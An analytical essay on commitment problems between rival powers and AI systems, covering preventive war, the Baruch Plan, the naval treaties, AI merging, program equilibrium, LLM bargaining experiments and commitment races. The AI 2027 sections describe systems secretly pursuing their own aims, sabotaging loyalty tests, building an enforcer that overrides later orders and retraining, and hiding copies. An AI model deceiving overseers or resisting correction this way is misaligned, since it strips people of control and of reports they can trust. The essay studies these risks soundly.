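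The history of preventive war gives the theory some support, though shifting power was rarely the only cause. In 1914, German leaders were willing to risk a European war partly because Russia was growing stronger. Russia might have liked to promise never to threaten Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doesn't think fear of Russian growth caused the war by itself. German leaders also hoped Russia would back down, so bluffing and misjudgement played a part.

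### How AI could shift power

In today's AI race, leads last only months and their effects are limited. Labs can still catch up after falling behind, and they can revise promises they have made. Nobody has yet had to accept a permanently worse position because a rival's model was better.

This could change if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, technology would advance as much during a six-month negotiation as it previously did in five years. Two sides could begin the talks as equals and finish with one far ahead, so the weaker side would have reason to doubt any terms agreed in the first week.

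An agreement made before a shift in power might not survive it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates that a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, other countries could not then punish it for breaking earlier treaties. They would much prefer a shared superintelligence to a nuclear war, but they would have only the leading country's word that it would share.

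A decisive advantage also removes the reassurance in the last row of the table. Powell's formula assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today, which limits what A can demand because A also wants to avoid the damage. But if superintelligence let A conquer B with almost no destruction, B would have nothing left to bargain with. If B had an even chance of winning a war today that destroyed half of everything, it could still expect a quarter of the prize, which is better than nothing. B might therefore accept a terrible risk to stop A from gaining that advantage.

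*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty it identifies is that the penalties that make promises believable today may not matter later. Suppose the United States deposited $1 trillion with a neutral country and agreed to forfeit the money if it broke its word. That sum is huge now, but it might be trivial if superintelligence had made the US economy many times larger. A damaged reputation would also matter less to a country that no longer needed allies. An aggressive government could therefore behave well for years, then break its promise once it was strong enough.

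The other difficulty is that governments change. A Chinese leader might believe an American president's promise but not know who will hold the office in four years, or whether the prospect of so much power will change the current president. Promises by the labs wouldn't help much either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo, as evidence of American state power, although a private company had built it.

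Still, a rival doesn't need complete reassurance. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would use it for conquest. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, it puts the overall risk of conquest at 12.5%. A modest American effort that cut the chance of Washington using its advantage this way to 25% would halve the overall risk, which might be enough to make war the worse option. Patell and Guest think restraint would be very hard to prove to a rival that was certain of American dominance, but more feasible with realistic levels of doubt.

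### Would the lead last?

Some people think any lead would be too brief to have such effects. Spies could steal the leader's methods or a finished model's weights, and Rendall and colleagues cite several writers who expect espionage to make an advantage short-lived. Physical bottlenecks could also slow the leader. A superintelligent system might design a new weapon quickly, but its owner would still have to find materials, build factories and train people to use the weapon. Fearon himself makes a similar point about procurement and production in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

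A short lead gives the laggard less reason to attack because, as Patell and Guest point out, the laggard needs to trust the leader only until it catches up. But the leader may want to use its advantage before it disappears. In the earlier example, suppose A has a 90% chance of winning this year and will be back at 50% next year. A can expect 81% of the total value if it fights now, but at most about 57% if it waits, even if B gives it everything this year.

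Bottlenecks and espionage therefore have different effects, although both make A's lead temporary. If factories take years to build, A may never be able to win a war during its lead, so neither side has much reason to fight. If B can catch up only by stealing A's work after A has pulled ahead, there may be a short period in which A can win and knows that it soon won't be able to, which tempts it to attack.

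There are also practical reasons to doubt that a laggard would attack. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using them, and that no obvious level of AI progress would justify a war. Both objections are strongest now and would weaken if everyone could see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly. Governments would then have a clearer trigger for an attack, and Rendall and colleagues think they might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

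### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was trying to build its own. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the two governments' talks on putting the technology under international control and why those talks failed.

The most detailed American proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write. It proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The plants would be spread among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, each would have some on its own territory and none would gain too much by walking out. This safeguard didn't depend on anyone's promise. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, enforcement would have relied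 more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the official American plan in June, changed this. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, that no member of the Security Council could veto. His plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies. He said the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

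A few days later, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan with the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Americans could not accept this because they would have had to disarm before they knew whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

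Each side's plan required the other to weaken itself first. Under Baruch's, the United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the process. In return, the Soviet Union would have received what *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls a "pinky promise" that the United States would disarm later. Under Gromyko's, the Soviet Union could have waited for the Americans to destroy their bombs and continued its own programme.

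The order of the steps in the American plan probably mattered more than the veto, which Baruch concentrated on. Zaidi and Dafoe note that, with or without a vote, the only serious punishment for a great power would have been war. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission supported the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

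The commitment problem was not the only cause. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and didn't want foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and hoped to use it in diplomacy. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the plan, although the proposed order gave each side a good reason to refuse.

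The aftermath also counts against the gloomiest reading of the theory. The United States didn't attack even though it was losing its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, perhaps partly because American officials were slow to see the shift coming. But President Eisenhower understood it by 1953, and he still didn't start a war. He wrote that year that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. Powell cites this as a separate commitment problem, in which a state attacks to escape the cost of staying armed.

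### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The great powers had more success with battleships. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were each planning expensive new fleets. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their largest warships:

| Country | Battleship and battlecruiser limit (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
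| **United States** | 525,000 | 5 |
| **Britain** | 525,000 | 5 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 3 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 1.67 |

They also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total and accepted 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which would make it harder for them to fight near Japan.

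The treaty suited the balance of power at the time. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress didn't want to pay for it, and the Americans scrapped most of the battleships they were building. Fearon describes a similar remedy, in which a rising state limits its own strength so that others have less reason to fear it. Japan got a smaller fleet than America's but a better ratio than it could have expected from an unrestricted race.

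It also helped that battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. If one state cheated, the others would have time to respond, so nobody had to rely much on trust. States did cheat on a smaller scale, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. The powers also competed in types of ships whose total tonnage the treaty hadn't limited. In 1930, a second treaty in London limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies.

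By then, many Japanese naval officers considered the lower ratio a humiliation. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi in November 1930, after he pushed the London treaty through over the navy's objections. The government that signed in 1922 cared more about good relations with the West than its successors did, the kind of change in intentions that Patell and Guest worry about. Japan also had reason to expect its position to get worse, because the United States had not built all the ships it was allowed, and in 1934 Congress authorised the navy to do so.

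Japan demanded equal naval limits, and the other parties refused. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The limits had held for well over a decade. They ended when Japan no longer accepted its share, although the parties could still count each other's ships.

### Deals made before and after superintelligence

The Baruch Plan suggests how a deal made before anyone has superintelligence could fail. Suppose the United States asked China to open its data centres now and promised to share the benefits of superintelligence later. China would give up its secrets at once, then depend on American goodwill when America needed China least. If the Baruch Plan is a guide, China would refuse and both countries would keep building. A deal would have a better chance if both sides took small steps at the same time, or if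 they placed important facilities in each other's territory, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed. A joint halt would avoid the promise to share later, but the country that was behind would have to accept staying behind for as long as the halt lasted.

The naval treaties suggest that a ratio might work for a while. Governments could agree on how many advanced chips each may have, since they can count chips and a new chip factory takes years to build. But a chip limit would constrain power less than a tonnage limit did. Suppose two countries agree on a ratio of 5 to 3. The country with more chips improves its algorithms so that the useful output of each chip triples every year, while the other country's only doubles. After three years, the ratio of useful output is nearly 6 to 1, though neither has added a chip. The weaker side would want to renegotiate long before then, and the stronger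 side would have little reason to agree.

Once several parties have superintelligence, the prediction depends on whether their systems are still improving quickly. If they are roughly equal and progress has slowed, the main obstacle of 1946 shrinks, because each side has something of similar value to give up at every step. The United States and the Soviet Union made their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, when both had arsenals so large that more warheads made little difference to either side's ability to retaliate. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. If a slightly better system keeps bringing a large advantage, the balance of power could keep shifting indefinitely.

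If the naval case is a guide, even a good settlement between equals would need regular revision. Agreements between owner-controlled systems would have the same weakness as the treaties of the 1920s, since a new government could reject what an old one had signed. Independent systems might have steadier aims than Japanese cabinets did, but even a system whose aims never changed would have reason to demand a larger share once it became stronger, unless it had found a technical way to bind itself. Japan's two years' notice was useful because its rivals could build ships in that time. If a superintelligent system could double its strength in a week, the others would need either a notice period shorter than that or enough reserve strength to survive being overtaken.

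## Whether AI systems could bind themselves to agreements

The naval treaties and the plans of 1946 relied on promises that governments could break. Some writers think AI systems, because they are software, could make agreements they can't break. Two systems could replace themselves with a single one that serves both, or each could show the other the program that will make its decisions. If either method works, most of the trouble caused by shifting power disappears, and several superintelligent systems could coordinate better than people ever have.

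### Merging

In *trade or merge?* (2008), Wei Dai compared two AI systems to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. Merging removes some of these problems but adds another, because the managers and staff of the new company have interests of their own. Dai thought AI systems could merge without this added problem by building a third system that serves a mixture of their aims, then giving it everything they know and own.

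The mixture is a weighted average of the two systems' utility functions. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the system prefers. Suppose A wants to prove theorems, B wants to map the stars, and together they have 100 units of resources. Each system's benefit is the square root of the resources spent on its aim, so extra units matter less and less. If the successor spends *x* units on theorems and gives A's aim a weight of *w*, it chooses *x* to maximise

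*w*√*x* + (1 − *w*)√(100 − *x*).

The alternative is a war that A would win with probability 0.6 and that would destroy 30 of the 100 units:

| | Units spent on A's aim | Benefit to A | Benefit to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successor with *w* = 0.5** | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| **Successor with *w* = 0.6** | 69 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| **Successor with *w* = 0.75** | 90 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| **War** | 70 or 0 | 5.0 on average | 3.3 on average |

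Both systems prefer merging to war at any weight between about 0.37 and 0.74, but they still have to bargain over which weight to use.

Once the two systems have merged, nobody needs to enforce the deal. In the earlier die example, the stronger side attacked after losing the roll because it still had an army. After a merger, neither A nor B exists as a separate party, so A has no army of its own and can't grow stronger than B. The two systems only have to check the successor once, while they are building it. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

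Systems that couldn't merge might each rewrite their aims to match the agreed mixture, with a trusted third party checking that they had done so. Dai noticed that this process could stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain to check them.

A simple weighted average can also leave one system with nothing. If each system's benefit were equal to the resources spent on its aim, with no square root, a successor with *w* = 0.6 would spend all 100 units on A's theorems and none on B's maps. If it then discovered a way to map ten times as many stars per unit, it would switch everything to maps. Each system would be foolish to accept an outcome in which its own aim gets nothing, so they would need to write a minimum for each aim into the successor.

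States have merged too, with less reliable results. In 1707, England and Scotland replaced their parliaments with a single one, and Scotland got 45 of the 558 seats in its House of Commons. The treaty protected the Scottish church, but five years later the new parliament restored landowners' right to choose the church's ministers. Many Scots considered this a breach of the treaty, but they no longer had a parliament that could object. The union survived, but its English majority could reinterpret the terms. Dai's successor would have no majority faction, provided its builders could fix its aims permanently.

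### Programs that read each other

Systems that want to stay separate could use the second method. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. Suppose two players meet only once in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects). Instead of choosing a move, each submits a program that will choose for it:

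1. A submits the program "If the other program is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."
2. B submits exactly the same text.
3. Each program compares the two texts, finds that they match, and cooperates. Both players get 3.
4. If B had submitted anything else, the texts would have differed and A's program would have defected. B would have got 1 at most.

Neither player can gain by switching to another program, so cooperation is stable. A player who cheats is punished in the same round, whereas in the repeated game the victim had to survive to the next round to punish the cheat.

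Tennenholtz also proves that, for any number of players, programs can stabilise any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. Each program reads all the others, and if one differs from what was agreed, the rest make the moves that hurt that player most. Fifty parties could therefore punish one cheat without accidentally ending their cooperation with each other, because they would all know who had cheated.

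However, the theorem considers only one player cheating at a time, and under it unfair deals are as stable as fair ones. In the same game, the programs could have A always cooperate while B cooperates half the time, which gives A an average of 1.5 and B an average of 4. A has no reason to switch programs, because it would then get no more than 1. Mutual defection is also stable, since a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

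More importantly, the game assumes that the submitted program makes the decision. A government could submit a cooperative program and then send in its army anyway. Rivals would need a way to check that the program they had read controlled everything that mattered.

### Cooperating without identical code

Requiring identical text makes cooperation fragile, because one extra space is enough to cause mutual defection. Rivals could agree on a text in advance, as they do with treaties, but the same program may not suit two systems with different designs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) relaxes the requirement. One of its programs, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

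Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each waits for proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove that a certain statement would be true if it were provable. Then, by the theorem, the system can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates, even if two people wrote the programs in completely different ways. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that the program will cooperate.

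Very simple programs can bind themselves to agreements by reading each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that researchers have achieved this only with programs written in a special logical language, and it calls formally verifying an adversary's program "hopeless in practice". In an open tournament in 2013, entrants could submit any program and have it read its opponents' code. The top three programs played at random, without using that code.

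A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if A's program runs B's, which runs A's, neither ever finishes. One solution, which Glass credits to Oesterheld (2019), is to add randomness. Suppose each program cooperates immediately with probability 0.05, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. The chain ends after 20 steps on average, always with cooperation, and each earlier program copies that choice. If a program always defected, its opponent would cooperate only one time in twenty, so the defector's average payoff would be 1.2 instead of 3.

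### Experiments with language models

Language models can read code without proving anything about it, and researchers have begun to test how well they can predict what a program will do this way. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string. Programs that used chance were harder to predict.

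Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. After each match, each copy could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some copies had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The copies told to deceive wrote misleading code but didn't score much higher than their opponents.

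The researchers simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest cooperators and of deceivers were both stable. In a game about collecting coins, the plain score-maximisers replaced every other type. Readable code therefore made cooperation possible but not usual. The programs did most of their code-reading in the first match. After that, the copies mainly responded to how their opponents had played, as people do in an ordinary repeated game.

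Glass replaced code with plain English. In its game, one player has a sum of money and decides whether to split it equally or keep it all, after reading the other's written strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and worked out what the first player would do. Each of nine strategies played against all nine, including itself. "Mirror", which shares only with those who would share with it, won. A strategy that always kept the money came last. One that always shared came second to last, because four strategies took advantage of it or punished it.

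Two of the better strategies, "Cooperation coalition" and "Chivalry", did not share with each other, although both were meant to support cooperation. Cooperation coalition punishes anyone who is generous to cheats, because such generosity keeps cheating profitable. Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. The coalition takes money from players who always share, so Chivalry takes money from the coalition. Superintelligent systems that could read each other perfectly might also fail to cooperate if they disagreed about who deserved punishment.

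Glass's rules guarantee that each player follows its written strategy, so the experiment can't show how rivals would establish this for themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of providing such a guarantee. They had six versions of language models play four games in which each player is tempted to exploit the others. In some rounds of testing, the models could sign a contract that fined or paid them for certain moves, or let a mediator with a published plan move for them. In others, they played repeatedly with the same partner, or with new partners who could see their record. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. The last column gives the payoff after models that scored well have gradually replaced those that scored badly.

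| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After the better models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **New partners who see one's record** | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| **Same partner repeatedly** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

The models acted selfishly without these arrangements, but most used a binding agreement well when they had one. They wrote the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves and voted on which to use. But the researchers' software enforced the result, and rival superpowers would have to build such software because they have none above them.

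### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes how AI systems might bind themselves to an agreement. In one of its two endings, an American AI system called Safer-4 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 negotiate in 2028. The Chinese government believes DeepCent-2 is loyal, but the system is secretly pursuing its own aims. The two systems don't trust each other at all. They agree to design a new system together, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce their treaty, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries gradually replace their old chips with the new ones.

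Neither country has to find every old chip, because once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat most of its own machines. Hidden data centres would also be risky, because the treaty would oblige the country's own systems to look for them.

For both sides to trust this arrangement, several things would have to be true:

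- Somebody must know how to give a superintelligent system exactly the aims its builders intend. *AI 2027* assumes that anyone who can make such a system follow a company's rules can also make it follow a treaty.
- Each side must be able to check that the other hasn't hidden a secret loyalty in the design.
- The new chips must be unable to run anything else.
- Each side must be able to see the other replacing its chips, and neither must be able to win a war before they finish.

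The last condition is easier to meet than it sounds. If two countries with equal numbers of chips have each replaced 30% of them and one attacks, it would have 70% of its own chips on its side, and the other 30% and all of its rival's chips against it. If chips were a fair measure of strength, it would be outmatched by 130 to 70. A country with twice as many chips as its rival could still have the advantage until it had replaced a quarter of them. But it could replace that quarter first without much danger, since the new chips would also defend it against an attack. In 1946, by contrast, whichever side moved first would have made itself weaker.

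The second condition is harder to meet. Earlier in the story, American diplomats offer to prove that DeepCent-2 is disloyal if China lets them examine its weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. It agrees instead to run tests Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans suspect that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests. This supports Dai's view that two rivals may find it easier to check a system they are building together than one that already exists. But building a system together helps only a party that understands the design. In the scenario's other ending, both governments welcome a version of Consensus-1 that secretly serves the AI systems that built it rather than the people of either country.

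The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revisits the plan with three AI systems and adds a delay of nearly a year while factories make enough of the new chips. Until inspectors have better tools, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between most of the remaining chips. They also have to hope that hidden chips make up less than 5% of the total. The treaty could collapse at any point during those months. Even at the end, the three systems are only fairly sure that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1.

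These are stories, so the plan could be written to succeed. They are still useful for showing where it might fail, mostly in building the enforcer and getting through the changeover.

### Can anyone find the aims or read the weights?

Dai's proposal involves averaging two utility functions, but nobody can identify a utility function in today's AI systems. These systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Any aims such a system has may be too mixed up with the rest of it to separate.

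A system might not need to write down its aims to build a successor that serves them. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 has a confusing collection of drives and doesn't know which are its real goals. It builds a successor with the single aim of keeping the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later. Two systems could similarly build a successor that protects them both and divides resources between them. But the vaguer the successor's instructions are, the harder it is for each side to check that they are fair. A system whose aims were easy to separate might make a better partner, so competition could favour such systems if they were otherwise nearly as capable.

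Reading another system is a similar problem. Tennenholtz's program is only a few lines long, but it is hard to tell from a neural network's weights what the network will do. The programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments were readable because they were separate from the models that wrote them. Rivals could use such programs for narrow purposes, like releasing a payment when both sides have delivered their goods. But a short program couldn't stop the system that wrote it from launching an attack by other means.

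*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as "approximate interpreters" of another player's strategy, which is practical but gives up certainty. How accurate they would need to be depends on the stakes. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma reads the other correctly with probability *q*. An honest player cooperates if it thinks the other is honest, and a cheat always defects. With the payoffs used above, honesty is the better choice if *q* is above about 63%, so the 88% that o4-mini achieved would be more than enough. But if the payoff for cooperating with a defector is −100 instead of 0, cheating is the better choice unless *q* is above about 98%. Approximate interpreters could therefore be accurate enough for trade agreements long before they are accurate enough for disarmament.

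Better research into neural networks might solve both problems. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 comes to understand its own workings and rewrites much of itself as readable code. No current system can do anything like this, although AI may speed up the research that would make it possible.

### Hidden copies and unfamiliar minds

A government can find and lock up a person who breaks an agreement, because a person has only one body. An AI system could hide a copy of itself on another machine before it merged, then revive the copy later. It could also break a treaty in one place and keep operating elsewhere.

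A copy still needs chips and electricity, however. If A has handed 100 units of resources to a successor and kept one back, its copy starts with a hundredth of what the successor has. The successor can also search for the copy. As with hidden chips, though, these limits give little protection if one small system could carry out a decisive attack. Copying does not help a cheat in Tennenholtz's game, because the cheat is punished before it has time to hide.

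Another worry is that AI systems may be stranger to one another than people are. An American and a Chinese diplomat both fear death, get tired and have some idea of what would humiliate the other. Two AI systems might have such different aims and ways of thinking that neither could predict what the other would do. GPT-4o, one of the older models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, was hard to predict in a similar way. It sometimes worked out that one move was best, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". With mediators available, it got only 24% of the possible gains, while the four best models each got between 76% and 87%.

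GPT-4o was also the weakest of the six, so its behaviour may reflect a lack of ability more than an unfamiliar kind of mind. Today's developers also train their models on much the same human writing, which should make it easier for the models to understand one another. This may not last if later systems learn mostly from their own experience. Developers can also choose among many more kinds of mind than evolution has produced, and some of those should be very good at cooperating. It is less clear whether these would spread, since a system that took the benefits of cooperation without cooperating in return would do even better. Cooperative systems would have a secure advantage only if they could make sure that cooperation was mutual, which again depends on how well they can read one another.

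### Before the ability arrives

Most of these objections are about what AI systems can do at a given time. A sufficiently capable system might overcome them, but it could become dangerous first. Current models can write contracts but can't merge or prove what they will do. If AI systems' ability to make binding agreements improves slowly, there could be years in which several systems are able to start a devastating war but none can make a promise that the others believe. They would then face the same commitment problem as governments, probably with faster shifts in power.

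The prospect of a merger could make that period worse. If each side's weight in the successor depends on its strength, every side has a reason to build up its forces before signing. In the earlier example, raising A's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would permanently give its aim another 19 of the 100 units, so A might take considerable risks to get them.

Slow improvement has advantages for people, though. They would see AI systems make small agreements before large ones and could step in if the agreements looked harmful. They could also develop the necessary tools in advance. Chips that reveal what they are running would be useful for a treaty between governments today and could also shorten the dangerous transition to something like Consensus-1.

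### Systems that people can correct

Many AI researchers want people to be able to shut down or retrain an AI system that behaves badly. But a system that its owner can always change can't make a binding promise on its own. If an American system merged with a Chinese one, somebody would have to decide who could correct the successor. If either government could do so alone, it could rewrite the treaty, but if neither could, both would have given up control of the most powerful system in the world. Neither government could correct Consensus-1, since its duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later order.

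The case for easy coordination is therefore much stronger for independent systems than for owner-controlled ones. Two independent systems could merge if they both preferred the result. With owner-controlled systems, the governments would have to decide, and agreeing to a merger would mean permanently handing over their armies, which governments have hardly ever done voluntarily. Governments that refused might also fall behind those that agreed, which would pressure all of them to give up the ability to correct their systems.

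One compromise would be to let people correct the successor only if both governments agreed. Neither government could then break the treaty alone, and people would keep some control. But if the successor had a fault that happened to favour China, the United States would want to correct it and China could refuse.

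## How rivals divide the gains from cooperation

Two systems that can bind themselves to any agreement still have to choose one. Most deals are better for one side than for the other, and the Bach-or-Stravinsky game showed how two parties can end up with nothing because each holds out for its favourite. Stefan Torges argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that this could be a bigger obstacle for superintelligent systems than for the people building them. The argument goes like this:

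1. Intelligence helps a system find agreements that are good for everyone, but it doesn't settle which of them to choose.
2. Systems that different developers train separately may have different rules about what is fair, or different starting beliefs about each other.
3. The systems can't easily resolve this themselves, because any procedure for choosing between the rules favours someone.
4. Today's developers can't foresee which rule would favour them, so they may agree more easily than their systems will.

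If Torges is right, Kennedy and Khrushchev could still have failed to settle the Cuban missile crisis even if both had been superintelligent and had wanted to avoid nuclear war.

### Two kinds of equal share

Suppose A and B can share 100 units of energy if they agree on a division, and get nothing if they don't. A gets one unit of benefit from each unit of energy. B's machines are less efficient, so B gets only half a unit. If *a* and *b* are their benefits, they can reach any combination with

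*a* + 2*b* = 100.

A proposes that each take half of the 100 units of energy, which gives A a benefit of 50 and B a benefit of 25. B proposes that they benefit equally, so B takes two-thirds of the energy and each gets a benefit of 33.3. If A insists on 50 and B on 33.3, they need about 117 units, so both get nothing, although each would have done much better under the other's proposal.

Theorists have defended rules that lead to each of the two proposals. The table compares four rules in this case and in a second one, where B's benefit is the square root of its share, so the first few units help B most. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through the second case for the first three rules.

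| Rule | What it does | A's energy, first case | A's energy, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | Maximises the product of the two gains | 50 | 67 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | Gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get | 50 | 62 |
| **Egalitarian** | Maximises the smaller gain | 33 | 62 |
| **Utilitarian** | Maximises the total gain | 100 | 75 |

Even similar rules can lead to incompatible demands. In the second case, if A insists on its share under the Nash rule and B insists on its share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, their demands exceed the total by only 5 units, but they lose all 100.

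John Nash published his rule in 1950, and theorists still disagree about which rule is best. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues for maximising the sum of the sides' gains, each measured as a fraction of the most that side could get. In the first case above, that rule rates every full division as equally good, so it wouldn't help A and B choose one. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) finds that neither the Nash rule nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule meets its standard of rationality.

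Each rule also has a drawback. Stastny and colleagues point out that the Nash rule can leave one party worse off when there is more to share. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules require comparing one party's benefit with another's, which may be very hard for two AI systems with unrelated aims, such as proving theorems and mapping stars.

A system can have good reason to refuse an offer that is better than nothing. If it is known to accept any such offer, its rivals will offer it almost nothing. Torges suggests that AI systems could learn to refuse unfair offers because doing so leads to better results in training, or because they imitate people who do it. The habit protects a system as long as its rivals agree with it about what is unfair.

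Two systems may also disagree about what would happen if they fought. Suppose each side would lose 10 units by fighting and the winner would take all 100. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, it will want at least 60 units. If B thinks its own chance is 60%, it will want at least 50, so no division satisfies both. In Fearon's example of Russia and Japan, one side knew something the other didn't. Torges worries about systems that interpret the same evidence differently because they started with different beliefs, or priors. Those priors could depend on accidents of training, such as the random numbers a neural network starts with. Evidence often brings such beliefs closer together, but there might be very little evidence about wars between superintelligent systems.

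A and B could negotiate over which rule to use, or appoint a judge. But A knows that the Nash rule gives it more in the first case, so it will prefer a judge who favors that rule, and B will object. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". People often settle such disputes by following shared customs or accepting the authority of a court, but new kinds of systems with no one above them might have neither.

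### The rush to commit first

The ability to make binding promises can make this problem worse. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how parties may hurry to bind themselves before their rivals do. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve or crash. But if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

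Suppose A and B would normally split 100 units equally, but each can commit to a larger demand before seeing what the other has done. If only one commits, it gets its demand and the other takes what is left. If both commit, both get nothing. Committing to demand 60 raises a party's expected share only if the chance that the other has also committed is below 20%. For a demand of 90, that threshold rises to 80%, because a party that holds back risks being left with only 10.

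Suppose each side commits just often enough that the other gains nothing by changing its choice. With demands of 60, both sides commit at once 4% of the time, and each gets 48 on average. With demands of 90, both commit at once 64% of the time, and the average falls to 18. More extreme demands therefore tempt each side to commit more often, which leaves both with less on average.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each make a successor that will demand 60% of a resource, and neither can check what the other has done until later. The delay leads to incompatible demands, since a system that saw its rival's commitment immediately could accept the remaining 40%. Faster verification would therefore help, but it would also reward whichever system committed first.

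People find it hard to bind themselves completely to a commitment, but an AI system might do it by changing its own code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes credible commitment as "dual-use" because it can support extortion as well as treaties.

Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligent system might not avoid this danger, because the pressure is to commit early, before it has had time to think. It may therefore make its most important commitments when it is least wise. In one of his examples, two young AI systems bind themselves to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash share, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky share, so they go to war when they meet many years later.

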